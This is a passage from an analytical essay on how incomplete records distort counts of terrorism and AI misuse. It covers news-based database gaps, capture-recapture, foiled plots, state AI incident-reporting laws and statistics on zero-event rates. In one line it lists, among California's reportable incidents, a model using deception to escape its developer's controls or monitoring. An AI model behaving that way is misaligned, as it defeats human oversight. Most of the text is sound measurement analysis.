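Pape and START were comparing one news-based list with another. Behlendorf, Belur and Kumar (2016), in *Peering through the Kaleidoscope*, had something closer to an independent check. The police in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh kept a database of every reported event that they linked to the Naxalites, a Maoist insurgent movement. The researchers compared it with three news-based lists:

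- the GTD, which at that time used national and international news;
- the Worldwide Incidents Tracking System (WITS), a list that the US National Counterterrorism Center kept until 2011, also from national and international news;
- the South Asia Terrorism Portal (SATP), which an institute in New Delhi compiles from sources that include local and regional papers.

The researchers first applied the GTD's criteria for terrorism to all four databases. The police database had 1,436 events for the five years, but about 300 were extortion or looting and about 320 were exchanges of fire in which it was unclear who shot first. Removing the events that did not meet the criteria left 806 attacks in the police data, 296 in WITS, 197 in SATP and 24 in the GTD.

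Coders then looked for the same attack in different lists. They searched 14 days either side of each date, because police and newspapers often give different dates for the same event, and compared the location, target, type of attack and number killed. Where details were vague, they accepted the match. They counted two reports from the same district on the same day with the same type of target as one attack, even if only one report mentioned a death. They kept an attack on infrastructure separate from an attack on shoppers in a market. One author reviewed every match. Because the rules favoured matching, the databases' true coverage may be slightly lower than the published figures.

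WITS contained 256 of the 806 police-recorded attacks (32%), SATP 174 (22%) and the GTD 19 (2%). Together, the three databases contained 293 (36%), leaving 513 that appeared in none of them. Most of the missing attacks killed nobody. For example, the rebels destroyed telephone equipment nine times within two years, and none of the databases included any of these attacks. The GTD's 2% dates from before START added local news in 2012, so it does not represent the database's coverage today.

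Each yearly figure is the percentage of that year's police-recorded attacks that a database included. Comparing these percentages across years tests whether the share recorded stays constant.

| Attacks recorded by | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 451 | 144 | 98 | 65 | 48 |
| WITS | 168 (37%) | 18 (13%) | 36 (37%) | 21 (32%) | 13 (27%) |
| SATP | 69 (15%) | 31 (22%) | 37 (38%) | 21 (32%) | 16 (33%) |
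| GTD | 4 (1%) | 2 (1%) | 1 (1%) | 5 (8%) | 7 (15%) |

Between 2005 and 2009, attacks in the police records fell by 89%, while the GTD's matched entries rose from 4 to 7. Those counts are too small to show a trend, but a global total adds up many counts like them. The share of police-recorded attacks that the GTD captured grew mainly in 2008 and 2009, after a new contractor took over collection. During those years the GTD's compilers also used SATP as a source of leads.

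WITS had larger numbers but still showed the wrong trend. Its matched attacks doubled from 18 in 2006 to 36 in 2007, while the police count fell by about a third, from 144 to 98. Behlendorf and colleagues suspect that WITS staff started drawing on SATP around then, because the two lists have similar totals from 2007 onwards.

Over the whole five years, however, the WITS count fell by 92%, close to the fall in the police data. The ninefold decline in violence was large enough to be visible in WITS despite a threefold change in the share of attacks recorded, but the smaller decline between 2006 and 2007 was not. For comparison, Miessler's list of AI-related cyberattacks is on course to grow two and a half times between 2025 and 2026. The share of attacks that WITS recorded grew by more than that in a single year, without a sudden change in public interest like the one in AI.

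### Small attacks go missing and large ones mostly do not

The databases also overstated the average number of deaths per attack. The researchers grouped the attacks by number killed, which allows a rough estimate of the average if each attack in the "five or more" group is counted as exactly five deaths.

| Killed in the attack | Police | WITS | SATP | GTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 497 | 96 | 51 | 7 |
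| 1 | 284 | 141 | 104 | 6 |
| 2 | 14 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 or more | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Deaths per attack | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 1.37 |

The average number of deaths per attack was 0.44 in the police data (352 deaths in 806 attacks) and 0.77 in WITS (197 deaths in 256 attacks). Both sources covered the same rebels and weapons, but the WITS average was higher because it included 52% of the attacks that killed somebody and only 19% of those that did not.

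The news-based lists did much better on the deadliest attacks. The police recorded eleven attacks that killed three or more people, and WITS and SATP each had all eleven, though the GTD had only five. Eleven is a small sample, so a database that normally missed one such attack in five would still have about a 9% chance of including them all. But the pattern makes sense, since a reporter is far more likely to travel for three deaths than for a burnt telephone exchange. News-based totals of deaths are therefore more complete than news-based counts of attacks. WITS had under a third of the attacks but, by the same calculation, 56% of the deaths.

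Iraq Body Count, a project that tallied civilian deaths from public sources such as the press, found something similar after WikiLeaks released US military logs. Its *Iraq War Logs* (2010) estimated that the logs contained 15,000 civilian deaths that the project had not known about, most of them in incidents that killed one to three people. The size at which news coverage becomes reliable depends on what else is happening. In Andhra Pradesh, WITS recorded every attack that killed three people, but such attacks could go unnoticed in Iraq, presumably because so many people were dying there.

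The bias towards large events is fairly good news for anyone counting AI catastrophes, meaning incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. If misuse had caused fifty deaths in one place, somebody would almost certainly have reported the deaths, but the report might not mention AI's role. The count of zero is therefore more likely to be wrong because AI's role in a disaster went unreported than because the disaster itself did. The same bias is a problem for anyone who uses the sizes of recorded attacks to estimate how likely a very large one is, because leaving out small attacks makes large ones look more common than they are.

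The databases were also largely right about where the violence was. Khammam and Visakhapatnam were among the top three districts in every dataset. But the news-based databases understated the share of attacks in at least one important district. Karimnagar had 9% of the attacks in the police data but only 3% in WITS and 4% in SATP. It was the site of an important development in the state's counterterrorism strategy, and researchers who relied on the news would have had trouble judging whether that policy worked. Behlendorf and colleagues nonetheless describe the trends over time in the three databases as roughly similar, and say the databases differ mostly in how many attacks they recorded. That seems fair for the long decline, but it seems to understate the differences in single years.

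### Faults in the police data

Police records have their own gaps, so the percentages above are not shares of all attacks. Between 9% and 13% of the attacks in each news-based list had no match in the police data. Of SATP's 17 unmatched attacks, 10 had killed somebody. Recording habits also changed. The original police database has 23 cases of rebels burning the national flag, all from two districts in August 2004 and August 2005. The researchers think it more likely that particular officers chose to record this offence for a while than that the rebels suddenly started and then stopped. Indian police also work under political pressure, and some have deliberately omitted or invented events.

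The most serious worry is that the police recorded attacks less thoroughly as the conflict went on, which would exaggerate the fall from 451 attacks in 2005 to 48 in 2009. Comparing their records with SATP offers a rough check. The police recorded 137 of the 143 attacks in SATP for 2005 to 2007 (96%), but only 37 of 48 for 2008 and 2009 (77%). Correcting the police totals by these percentages gives about 470 attacks in 2005 and 62 in 2009, still a fall of 87%. The correction assumes that the police were no more likely to miss attacks absent from SATP than attacks included in it. If they missed minor attacks much more often in the later years, the true fall was smaller, but it would still be large unless they missed most of the attacks in 2009.

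### Press freedom

Andhra Pradesh is a favourable case, because India has a free press in many languages. Where a government controls the news, a database compiled from news will miss more attacks. Suppose two countries each suffer 100 attacks in a year, and reporters can cover 60 in one and 15 in the other. The database then shows four times as much terrorism in the country with the freer press, and a researcher may conclude that open societies attract terrorists.

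Drakos and Gofas (2006), in *The Devil You Know but Are Afraid to Face*, warned that this kind of underreporting may have distorted existing findings about terrorism, and that researchers had not dealt with it systematically. In a follow-up, *The size of under-reporting bias in recorded transnational terrorist activity*, Drakos (2007) estimated the underreporting from how recorded terrorism, type of government and press freedom vary together, and called the bias "quite sizable". Drakos inferred the missing attacks from a statistical model, whereas the Andhra Pradesh researchers could look up each one.

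Counts of AI misuse depend on how open companies are, much as counts of terrorism depend on press freedom. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the incident databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. That may be because so many people use its models, because English-speaking reporters watch it closely, or because it publishes misuse it has caught. No company can make such disclosures about a model that a criminal has downloaded, so a low count of incidents with downloaded models would be weak evidence that they are rarely misused, just as a count of one terrorist incident in North Korea is weak evidence that terrorism is rare there.

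### Estimating the missing events from overlapping lists

Researchers seldom have a police database to compare with, so they sometimes estimate the number of missing events from the overlap between incomplete lists. The method is called capture-recapture, because ecologists use it to count animals. A biologist catches 60 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A week later the biologist catches 50 fish and finds marks on 30 of them. If 60% of the second catch carries a mark, then the first catch was probably about 60% of all the fish in the lake, which puts the total at 100. In general:

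estimated total = (events on list A × events on list B) ÷ events on both lists

Here the estimate is 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100 fish. The two catches contain 80 different fish, so an estimated 20 were never caught.

*All is Not Lost with Incomplete Datasets*, from HRDAG, a group that estimates the number of unrecorded victims of violence, traces the idea to the statistician John Graunt in the 1600s. The Strauss Center's *No News Is Good News* describes Cullen Hendrix and Idean Salehyan's proposal to apply it to event datasets that miss some events because of underreporting.

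The formula works only if the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change an event's chance of being on the other. Lists that draw on the same news aren't independent. Suppose that criminals misuse AI 1,000 times and newspapers report 200 of the cases. Two databases each pick up a random half of the reported cases, so each has 100 and they share 50. The formula gives 100 × 100 ÷ 50 = 200, which is the number of cases in the newspapers and leaves out the other 800.

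Even without shared sources, the estimate is too low if some events are much easier to notice than others. If two independent databases each catch 80% of 100 large attacks and 10% of 900 small ones, each has 80 + 90 = 170 attacks, and they share 64 + 9 = 73. The formula then gives about 396, but the true total is 1,000. Applying it separately to large and small attacks and adding the results would give the right answer, but only if the analyst knows which features make an attack noticeable.

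The formula badly underestimates the number of attacks in Andhra Pradesh. The overlap between WITS and SATP is not published directly, but the combined total of 293 attacks implies that it was between 137 and 156. The lower figure gives the higher estimate, 256 × 174 ÷ 137, or about 325 attacks, whereas the police recorded 806. An analyst with only the two news-based lists would have concluded that the lists already covered most of the violence. Both causes of error were present. The staff of WITS used SATP as a source for part of the period, and fatal attacks were much more likely to appear on either list.

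Better versions of the method allow for this. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) covers 1,562 recorded incidents in which migrants died or went missing at sea between 2014 and 2025. Zens and Sigman noted whether international organisations, governments, charities or the media had reported each one. They did not assume that these sources were independent, since a newspaper may repeat a coast guard's press release. Their model sorts incidents into hidden groups, each with its own typical death toll and its own chances of reaching each type of source. They estimate that the records include 60–71% of the deadly incidents and 66–85% of the deaths. As in Andhra Pradesh, larger incidents were more likely to be recorded. The model still cannot detect a sort of incident that never reaches any source, because such incidents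 do not appear in the overlaps between sources.

Applying the method to the current AI databases would be a mistake. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both depend mainly on news, so the formula would at best estimate how many incidents the news had covered. MIT's tracker would not work as the second list because it only relabels entries from the AI Incident Database. Every event in it is on both lists, so the formula would put the number of missed incidents at zero.

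Matching the entries would also be difficult because, as Mengesha and colleagues note, some entries in both databases cover more than one event. If an analyst doesn't recognise that two entries describe the same event, the overlap shrinks and the estimate goes up. The databases' reliance on the same news reports pushes the estimate down, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

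A useful second list of misuse cases would have to come from a source other than the news, such as an AI company's own logs, police files or a survey of victims. It would also need enough detail about each case to match it against the first list. A company's count of banned accounts doesn't help, because nobody can check which of those accounts belong to incidents already on a list.

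## Whether failed and foiled attempts are counted

Counting rules can exclude an attack even if it was widely reported. In 2006, British authorities stopped a plot to bring down several airliners over the Atlantic. The case led to limits on liquids in hand luggage, but the Global Terrorism Database (GTD) does not list it, presumably because the plotters never set out.

### The rule in the Global Terrorism Database

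START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021) says an attack can be counted only if the attackers were "out the door", on their way to carry it out. Planning, reconnaissance and acquiring supplies are not enough. An attack that fails after that point can still count, and START marks it as unsuccessful.

Whether the database counts a plot that ends in arrest therefore depends on when the police act. A raid on a flat where someone is building a bomb produces no entry, but stopping gunmen on their way to an attack produces one if there is evidence that an assault was imminent. A planted bomb that fails to go off counts as an unsuccessful attack, while one that explodes counts as a success even if the building stays standing.

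It is less clear whether hoaxes count. The GTD's definition of terrorism covers "threatened or actual use" of force, and its list of weapons includes fakes that the attacker claimed were real, so a hijacking with a dummy bomb can qualify. The coders would have to decide whether a phone call about a nonexistent bomb was an immediate threat of violence.

Other databases use different rules. According to Dahl's *The Plots that Failed* (2011), WITS, the US government's former list, left out failed attacks, foiled attacks and hoaxes. People could still disagree about whether an attack had failed. On Christmas Day 2009, a man set off a bomb on an airliner. The agency that ran WITS counted this as an attack because the device had detonated, but Dahl counted it as a failure because it had caused no deaths or significant damage.

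### Plots and attacks in Europe

Political scientists usually measure terrorism by executed attacks and look for factors that predict them. In *Plots, Attacks, and the Measurement of Terrorism*, Hegghammer and Ketchley (2025) examined whether leaving out foiled plots distorts the results. They studied how plots and attacks correlate, and analysed jihadism in Europe using each as the measure. They found that common research designs could give different results depending on the measure, and that adjusting for the capability of a state's security services did not solve this problem.

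The difficulty is that the number of attacks depends on two things:

attacks = plots × share of plots that get through

Suppose a country has 100 plots every year, and the police go from stopping 40 of them to stopping 70. Attacks fall by half, from 60 to 30, although as many people as before are trying to kill. A researcher who counts only attacks may credit the fall to a better economy or a change in immigration policy.

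Often only a small share of attempts succeed. Petter Nesser of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment spent nearly two decades building a dataset of jihadist plots and attacks in Western Europe. In *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)* (2024), Nesser calculates that counting only attacks would miss 58.2% of jihadist activity. In a keynote published by the University of Oslo, Nesser gave several examples of conclusions that change when foiled plots are included.

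| Question | Attacks only | Attacks and foiled plots |
|---|---|---|
| Was the jihadist threat to Europe fading in 2018? | Attacks were down by about half from the levels of 2016 and 2017 | There was more activity than in any year before 2015 |
| Was France an exceptional target? | It stood out as the main one | Britain also had a very high number of plots |
| How often did Islamic State followers' cases involve a foreign fighter, 2014–17? | 6 of 39 (15%) | 20 of 81 (25%) |

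The difference between France and Britain comes largely from policing. The British stopped 74% of plots and the French 41%, so 100 plots in each country would have produced 26 attacks in Britain and 59 in France. Anyone comparing only the attacks might look for the cause in how France treats its Muslim immigrants.

Attack counts also misrepresent how terrorists work. A 2016 study from Nesser's institute found that people acting alone went undetected in 57% of cases and groups in 26%. At those rates, if there were equal numbers of both kinds of plot, people acting alone would carry out 69% of the attacks. Groups tend to plan larger and more complicated attacks. Nesser thinks the airliner plot of 2006 could have killed more people than all jihadist attacks in Europe since the 1990s.

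Police in Europe foiled a disproportionate number of large plots, which makes it look as if few people attempt large attacks. The bias in Andhra Pradesh ran the other way, because news-based databases missed mostly small attacks. An analyst can't assume that the two biases cancel, because one depends on reporters and the other on the police.

### Dahl's 176 failed plots

Dahl used press reports, government statements and court records to collect 176 plots against American targets that failed between 1987 and October 2010. Of these, 103 were planned inside the United States or aimed at targets there. Dahl excluded plots in Iraq and Afghanistan, as well as hoaxes.

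| How the plot ended | Number |
|---|---|
| Police, intelligence services or other outsiders stopped it | 128 |
| The attackers tried and failed | 15 |
| The plotters called it off | 9 |
| Unknown or disputed | 24 |

The GTD's rule would clearly include only the 15 that reached an attempt, or 9% of the total, though it might also include a few of the others. In December 1999, for example, a customs agent became suspicious of Ahmed Ressam, the would-be "Millennium bomber", as he tried to enter the United States from Canada. Coders could disagree about whether Ressam was already on his way to an attack or still moving supplies.

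The figure of nine plots abandoned by their own planners is probably far too low, because a plotter who changes his mind and tells nobody leaves no record. One of the nine, Saajid Badat's plan to blow up an aircraft with a shoe bomb, became known only because the British later arrested him.

### What a count of foiled plots measures

Counting foiled plots raises a different problem, because somebody has to discover them. Of the 89 domestic plots that outsiders stopped, 66 involved informants, undercover agents or tips from the public. START's *Comparing Failed, Foiled, Completed and Successful Terrorist Attacks* found that authorities completely or partly foiled 82% of American jihadist plots, mostly through surveillance or informants who became involved early. If the FBI hires more informants, it will probably find more plots.

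Dahl's data include 55 failed plots from before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and 121 from the nine years afterwards, a rise from about 4 a year to 13. Some of the rise may be due to more plotting, but the authorities were also looking much harder, and the plot count alone doesn't show how much of the rise came from each.

Early arrests also leave doubt about what would have happened otherwise. Dahl discusses two cases that look alike in a tally. In the first, the FBI arrested six men from near Buffalo, New York, in 2002 after they had trained at an al-Qaeda camp in Afghanistan. President Bush cited the case as a broken terrorist cell, but investigators found no firm evidence that the men intended an attack. The second case began when a shop employee copying a customer's video onto a DVD saw footage of men firing what looked like automatic rifles and called the police. The FBI placed two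 informants in the group and watched it for 15 months. A jury later convicted five men of conspiring to kill soldiers at Fort Dix, a base in New Jersey.

Governments also choose what to disclose. They may keep a foiled plot secret to protect an informant, or publicise it to show that their policies work. Researchers at Syracuse University found that in the five years after the 2001 attacks, only about one in five American cases against people identified as international terrorists led to a conviction. Plotters' own claims are unreliable too. Khalid Shaikh Mohammed, who planned the 2001 attacks, claimed a part in at least 30 plots.

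Even genuine plots may not resemble the attacks that succeed. Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues (2016) compared jihadist killings in the United States between 1990 and 2014 with unsuccessful plots from the same period and found that the two differed in important ways, both in the people involved and in the crimes they intended. So 128 foiled plots should not be counted as 128 attacks that would otherwise have happened.

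Nesser accepts the need for scepticism about data on plots but doubts that official manipulation is a huge problem in democracies. For each plot, Nesser checks the evidence about the perpetrator, the target and the preparations. The dataset includes a plot if at least two of these are well documented and excludes it if all three are uncertain. That rule would probably exclude the Buffalo case, which had no known target. The rule can't correct for police effort, because a plot enters the data only if someone finds it.

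Counts of foiled plots and attacks are most useful when compared. More effective policing should raise the number of foiled plots and lower the number of attacks. If both rise, policing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and more people are probably plotting. If foiled plots rise while attacks fall, the number of people plotting could have risen or fallen.

### Where an attempt to misuse AI begins

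An attempt to misuse AI can end at several points. The model may refuse a request or answer only part of it. The company may notice what the user is doing and close the account. If neither stops the user, the attack may still fail, or it may do harm.

The GTD's "out the door" rule is awkward to apply to AI misuse. A hacker who scans a company's network is doing reconnaissance, which the GTD excludes, but an AI agent can go from scanning to breaking in within one session. With a biological weapon, most of the difficult work comes before anyone sets out to attack. A group that used a chatbot to help it grow a dangerous pathogen would not be counted until it set out to release the pathogen.

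A rule that counts every refused question has the opposite fault, because someone who asks about poisons may be a murderer, a novelist or a worried parent. A single question rarely reveals a target or any preparation, so it would usually fail Nesser's test.

What counts as one attempt is also unclear. The GTD treats events as separate if they happen at different times or places, so four truck bombs that explode almost at once in different parts of a city are four incidents. That rule does not help much when someone rewords the same question forty times in an evening. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists the treatment of repeated failures as unresolved.

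An example shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Suppose 10,000 people a year each try once to use a company's model to attack somebody. The company improves its safeguards between the first year and the second.

| How the attempt ended | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused, and the person gave up | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| The model partly answered, and the company closed the account in time | 400 | 800 |
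| The model helped, nobody noticed, and the person never attacked | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| The model helped, and the attack failed | 500 | 160 |
| The model helped, and the attack did harm | 100 | 40 |
| **All attempts** | **10,000** | **10,000** |

Nobody knows about the people in the third row, so they can't appear in any tally. Assume, generously, that every attack comes to light along with the AI's part in it. Four thresholds then give these totals:

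| What the tally counts | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every known attempt, including refusals | 4,000 | 8,000 | +100% |
| Known attempts in which the model gave some help | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |
| Attacks that someone launched | 600 | 200 | −67% |
| Attacks that did harm | 100 | 40 | −60% |

In the first year, the largest total is forty times the smallest. In the second year, a journalist could report that misuse had doubled, stayed the same or fallen by more than half, and cite a correct figure each time. The number of people trying to do harm was the same in both years. The second total stayed at 1,000 only because the company closed 400 more accounts and attackers launched 400 fewer attacks.

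Database editors could avoid much of this confusion by recording how far each attempt got. START does something similar by marking attacks as successful or unsuccessful, which lets researchers include or exclude the failures, as they cannot with a single total for "AI misuse incidents."

### What the law requires companies to report

Lawmakers have mostly set their thresholds at actual harm. California's law, SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* quotes as any of four things:

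- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage);
- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or unauthorised access or changes to them, if this leads to death or injury;
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

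A company must report a model that dangerously deceives it, even if no harm has been done. The other incidents it must report all involve actual harm, so it need not report a user who came close to building a weapon with the model's help.

New York adopted the same four categories in its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026. The Illinois law, SB 315, closely follows both states' definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The table compares these laws with the EU's AI Act and with the OECD's definitions, which impose no duty to report.

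| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Does a foiled misuse attempt qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in urgent cases | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in urgent cases | No |
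| Illinois, SB 315 | A critical safety incident, defined much as in the other two states | 72 hours, or 24 hours in urgent cases | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Almost certainly not |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident, such as one death | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | National authorities | No |
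| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office | No |
| OECD definitions | Nothing | None | Nobody, though a public monitor gathers cases from the news | Yes, as a hazard |

New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) applies its 24-hour deadline when a developer discovers that "a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk". On a plain reading, there must already be such an incident, so a plot in progress would not be enough. If a company learned that a user was days away from releasing a pathogen, it would surely call the police, but this clause does not appear to require it, and the state's count would not include the case if the police stopped the release.

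An earlier version of New York's law, published on the New York State Senate website, set a lower threshold. It defined a "safety incident" as any of several listed kinds of event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A foiled plot might have qualified if it fitted one of those kinds. If the state had counted incidents under that version, its total could have dropped after the amendment without any change in misuse.

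New York's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes some cases in which people die. It leaves out risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a substantially similar form. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a massacre planned with a smaller model would not count.

The EU's threshold for severity is much lower than California's. One death can trigger a report, so the same year could produce many serious incidents in Europe and no catastrophes in California. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also calls for companies to collect and analyse data about their models after release, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither the code nor the act specifies a method for analysing these data. A company might therefore find many foiled attempts through its own monitoring and have no serious incident to report.

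The public will learn little about individual cases. California's reports are not open to public-records requests, according to CalMatters (2025), and the state may redact trade secrets even from the copies it shares with legislators. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the state may also pass the reports to the governor and the federal government. New York exempts its reports from disclosure and will publish anonymised, aggregated information each year from 2028. In the EU, Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement to publish the reports or even to combine those sent to different authorities.

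There is a reasonable case for starting with strict rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that a tightly defined set of harms makes reporting more consistent and complete. Companies would find it harder to dispute whether 50 people had died than whether a user had been serious. But the official count of catastrophic misuse will probably be zero in most years, whether companies stopped no serious plots or a hundred.

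The same California report recommends adding voluntary reports from users to the compulsory ones from developers. California and New York both let members of the public report only critical safety incidents, so someone who knew of a foiled plot would have no category to report it under.

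## What a few years without a catastrophe can show

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the record of misuse since chatbots became widely used covers about four years. Even if none of that misuse caused a catastrophe, the true rate of catastrophes could be anything from almost zero to one every 16 months.

### Events near the threshold

A catastrophe here again means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The public tallies contain an event of that size. On 28 February 2026, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran. The OECD monitor's machine-written entry, *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), blames a military AI system, "reportedly Claude", and gives a death toll of 165–180. The AI Incident Database also lists the strike and names Anthropic's Claude and Palantir's Maven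 Smart System as the systems allegedly involved.

Later reporting makes AI's role doubtful. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources, including former military officials, who blamed humans. Investigators found that the military had missed an analyst's note and that its systems did not share data, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A mistaken strike would also be an accident rather than misuse. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* disputes that reading, arguing that the people who chose the target may have knowingly accepted the risk of hitting civilians. But it also cites reporting that this strike did not necessarily involve the Claude-powered system. On balance, the strike does not belong in a count of AI misuse, though its death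 toll is among the highest in the databases.

The Palisades Fire of January 2025 is a weaker candidate. Bloomberg Law's *Man Accused of $37 Billion LA Fire Is Innocent, His Lawyer Says* (2026) puts the damage at $37 billion. Prosecutors charged a man with arson, alleging that he lit the fire with a barbecue lighter. Their evidence included his ChatGPT logs, among them an image he had made of a burning city. The jury split 10–2 in his favour (TechSpot, 2026), and the judge set a retrial for October 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *LA Palisades Fire Jury Fails to Reach Verdict in Arson Trial* (2026). Even if the prosecutors were right, the logs would show his state of mind, and ChatGPT would have played no part in starting the fire.

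Clearer cases of misuse are much smaller. Tech Against Terrorism, a group that monitors extremists online, has found more than 30 public cases in which AI helped with terrorism or mass violence and links them to more than 70 deaths in total, according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation. This definition of a catastrophe does not combine deaths from separate attacks. A school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada killed eight people, eight months after OpenAI had blocked the attacker's ChatGPT account, according to Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* (2026). In cybercrime, IBM (2026) put the average cost of an AI-enabled breach at $6 million, which is less than a hundredth of the threshold, though a single breach could have cost far more.

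The count of zero is least certain for armed groups such as Boko Haram. A raid that killed more than 50 people could have involved a chatbot without anyone recording it. However, HSToday notes that the study of the group's former members does not claim that AI enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, expects many more attacks that involve AI "one way or another", but doubts that AI will cause many more attacks, according to DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). If Dass is right, some large attack will eventually involve a chatbot, and the count will go from zero to one even if the chatbot made no difference.

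The calculations below use a count of zero and then show what changes if it should be one.

### The rule of three

Suppose that catastrophes happen independently of each other at a constant average rate of r per year. The number in any period then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, and the chance of seeing none in T years is:

chance of no events = e^(−rT)

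The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for r:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so rT = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, so r ≈ 3/T

If no events occur in T years, statisticians exclude rates above about 3/T at the 95% confidence level. They call this the rule of three. Doctors use the same rule with the number of patients in place of years. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* warns surgeons not to assume that a technique is safe because it hasn't harmed anyone yet.

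For four years, the limit is 3/4, or 0.75 catastrophes a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in any given year would be 53%, so the record cannot rule out a yearly risk that high. The table gives the chance of four years without a catastrophe at other rates.

| True rate of catastrophes | Chance of none in four years |
|---|---|
| 3 a year | 0.0006% |
| 1 a year | 2% |
| 0.75 a year | 5% |
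| 1 every 2 years | 14% |
| 1 every 10 years | 67% |
| 1 every 50 years | 92% |
| 1 every 100 years | 96% |

To exclude a rate of one per century, T would have to be 3/0.01, or 300 years. Excluding one per decade would take 30.

If one catastrophe had happened in the four years, the limit would rise to about 1.2 a year. The limit would also rise if investigators sometimes missed AI's role in a catastrophe. If they recognised it only half the time, four years with no recorded AI catastrophe would rule out only rates above 1.5 a year.

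The 95% means that if the true rate were 0.75 or more, four years without a catastrophe would occur at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.75, because that claim also requires a view about which rates were plausible before the four years began.

### How the estimate depends on the starting belief

Bayesian statistics makes that view explicit. The analyst begins with a prior, which is a probability for each possible rate, and updates it with the data. For Poisson events, a convenient choice is the gamma distribution, which has two settings, a and b. Roughly speaking, they describe a prior worth a events in b years of imaginary observation. The update only adds the real data to the imaginary data:

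estimated rate = (a + events observed) ÷ (b + years observed)

The estimate is the mean of the updated distribution. An analyst who wants to assume as little as possible might use the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice with a = 0.5 and b = 0. After four years without a catastrophe, the estimate is 0.5/4, or 0.125 a year. An analyst whose prior is equivalent to observing one event in 50 years starts at 0.020 a year, and the same four years lower the estimate only to 1/54, or 0.0185.

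| Prior | Estimate before | After four clean years | After four years with one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (a = 1, b = 0) | Undefined | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Jeffreys (a = 0.5, b = 0) | Undefined | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| One event in 5 years (a = 1, b = 5) | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| One event in 50 years (a = 1, b = 50) | 0.020 | 0.0185 | 0.037 |
| Same estimate, held weakly (a = 0.02, b = 1) | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.20 |

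The estimates after four years without a catastrophe range from 0.004 to 0.25, a factor of more than 60, although all use the same data. The flat and Jeffreys priors are both meant to be neutral, but the flat prior gives an estimate twice as high.

The last two rows start with the same estimate but end with very different ones. The strong prior of one event in 50 years outweighs four years of data. The weak prior carries only as much weight as one year of observation, so the data outweigh it. It represents the view that catastrophic misuse is probably close to impossible but might turn out to be common. Four years without a catastrophe greatly reassure someone who holds that view, and a single catastrophe would multiply the estimate by ten.

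Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, found the same sensitivity in a medical example. An old contrast agent, a dye used in scans, caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients. A new agent caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the known risk of the old one. Winkler and colleagues also tried a prior centred on the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new agent was less than five times as dangerous. This prior carried only as much weight as data from 28 patients, so after 167 patients without a reaction the estimate fell to 0.022%.

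They advise choosing a prior that reflects what people actually know and reporting the whole range of uncertainty. They warn against using the upper limit as a cautious estimate, because overestimating the existing rate of catastrophes can make the risk added by a new model look small. Suppose a regulator assumes an existing rate of 0.75 a year, to be safe. A new model that adds 0.05 a year then seems to raise the risk by only 7%. If the existing rate is really 0.02, the same model more than triples it.

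A prior for AI misuse is hard to justify. Medical researchers had an old contrast agent to compare with, but there is no equally close match for a frontier model. *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) extrapolates from smaller terrorist attacks to larger ones. An analyst can do the same for AI misuse, but that adds further assumptions.

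### Why four years may count as much less

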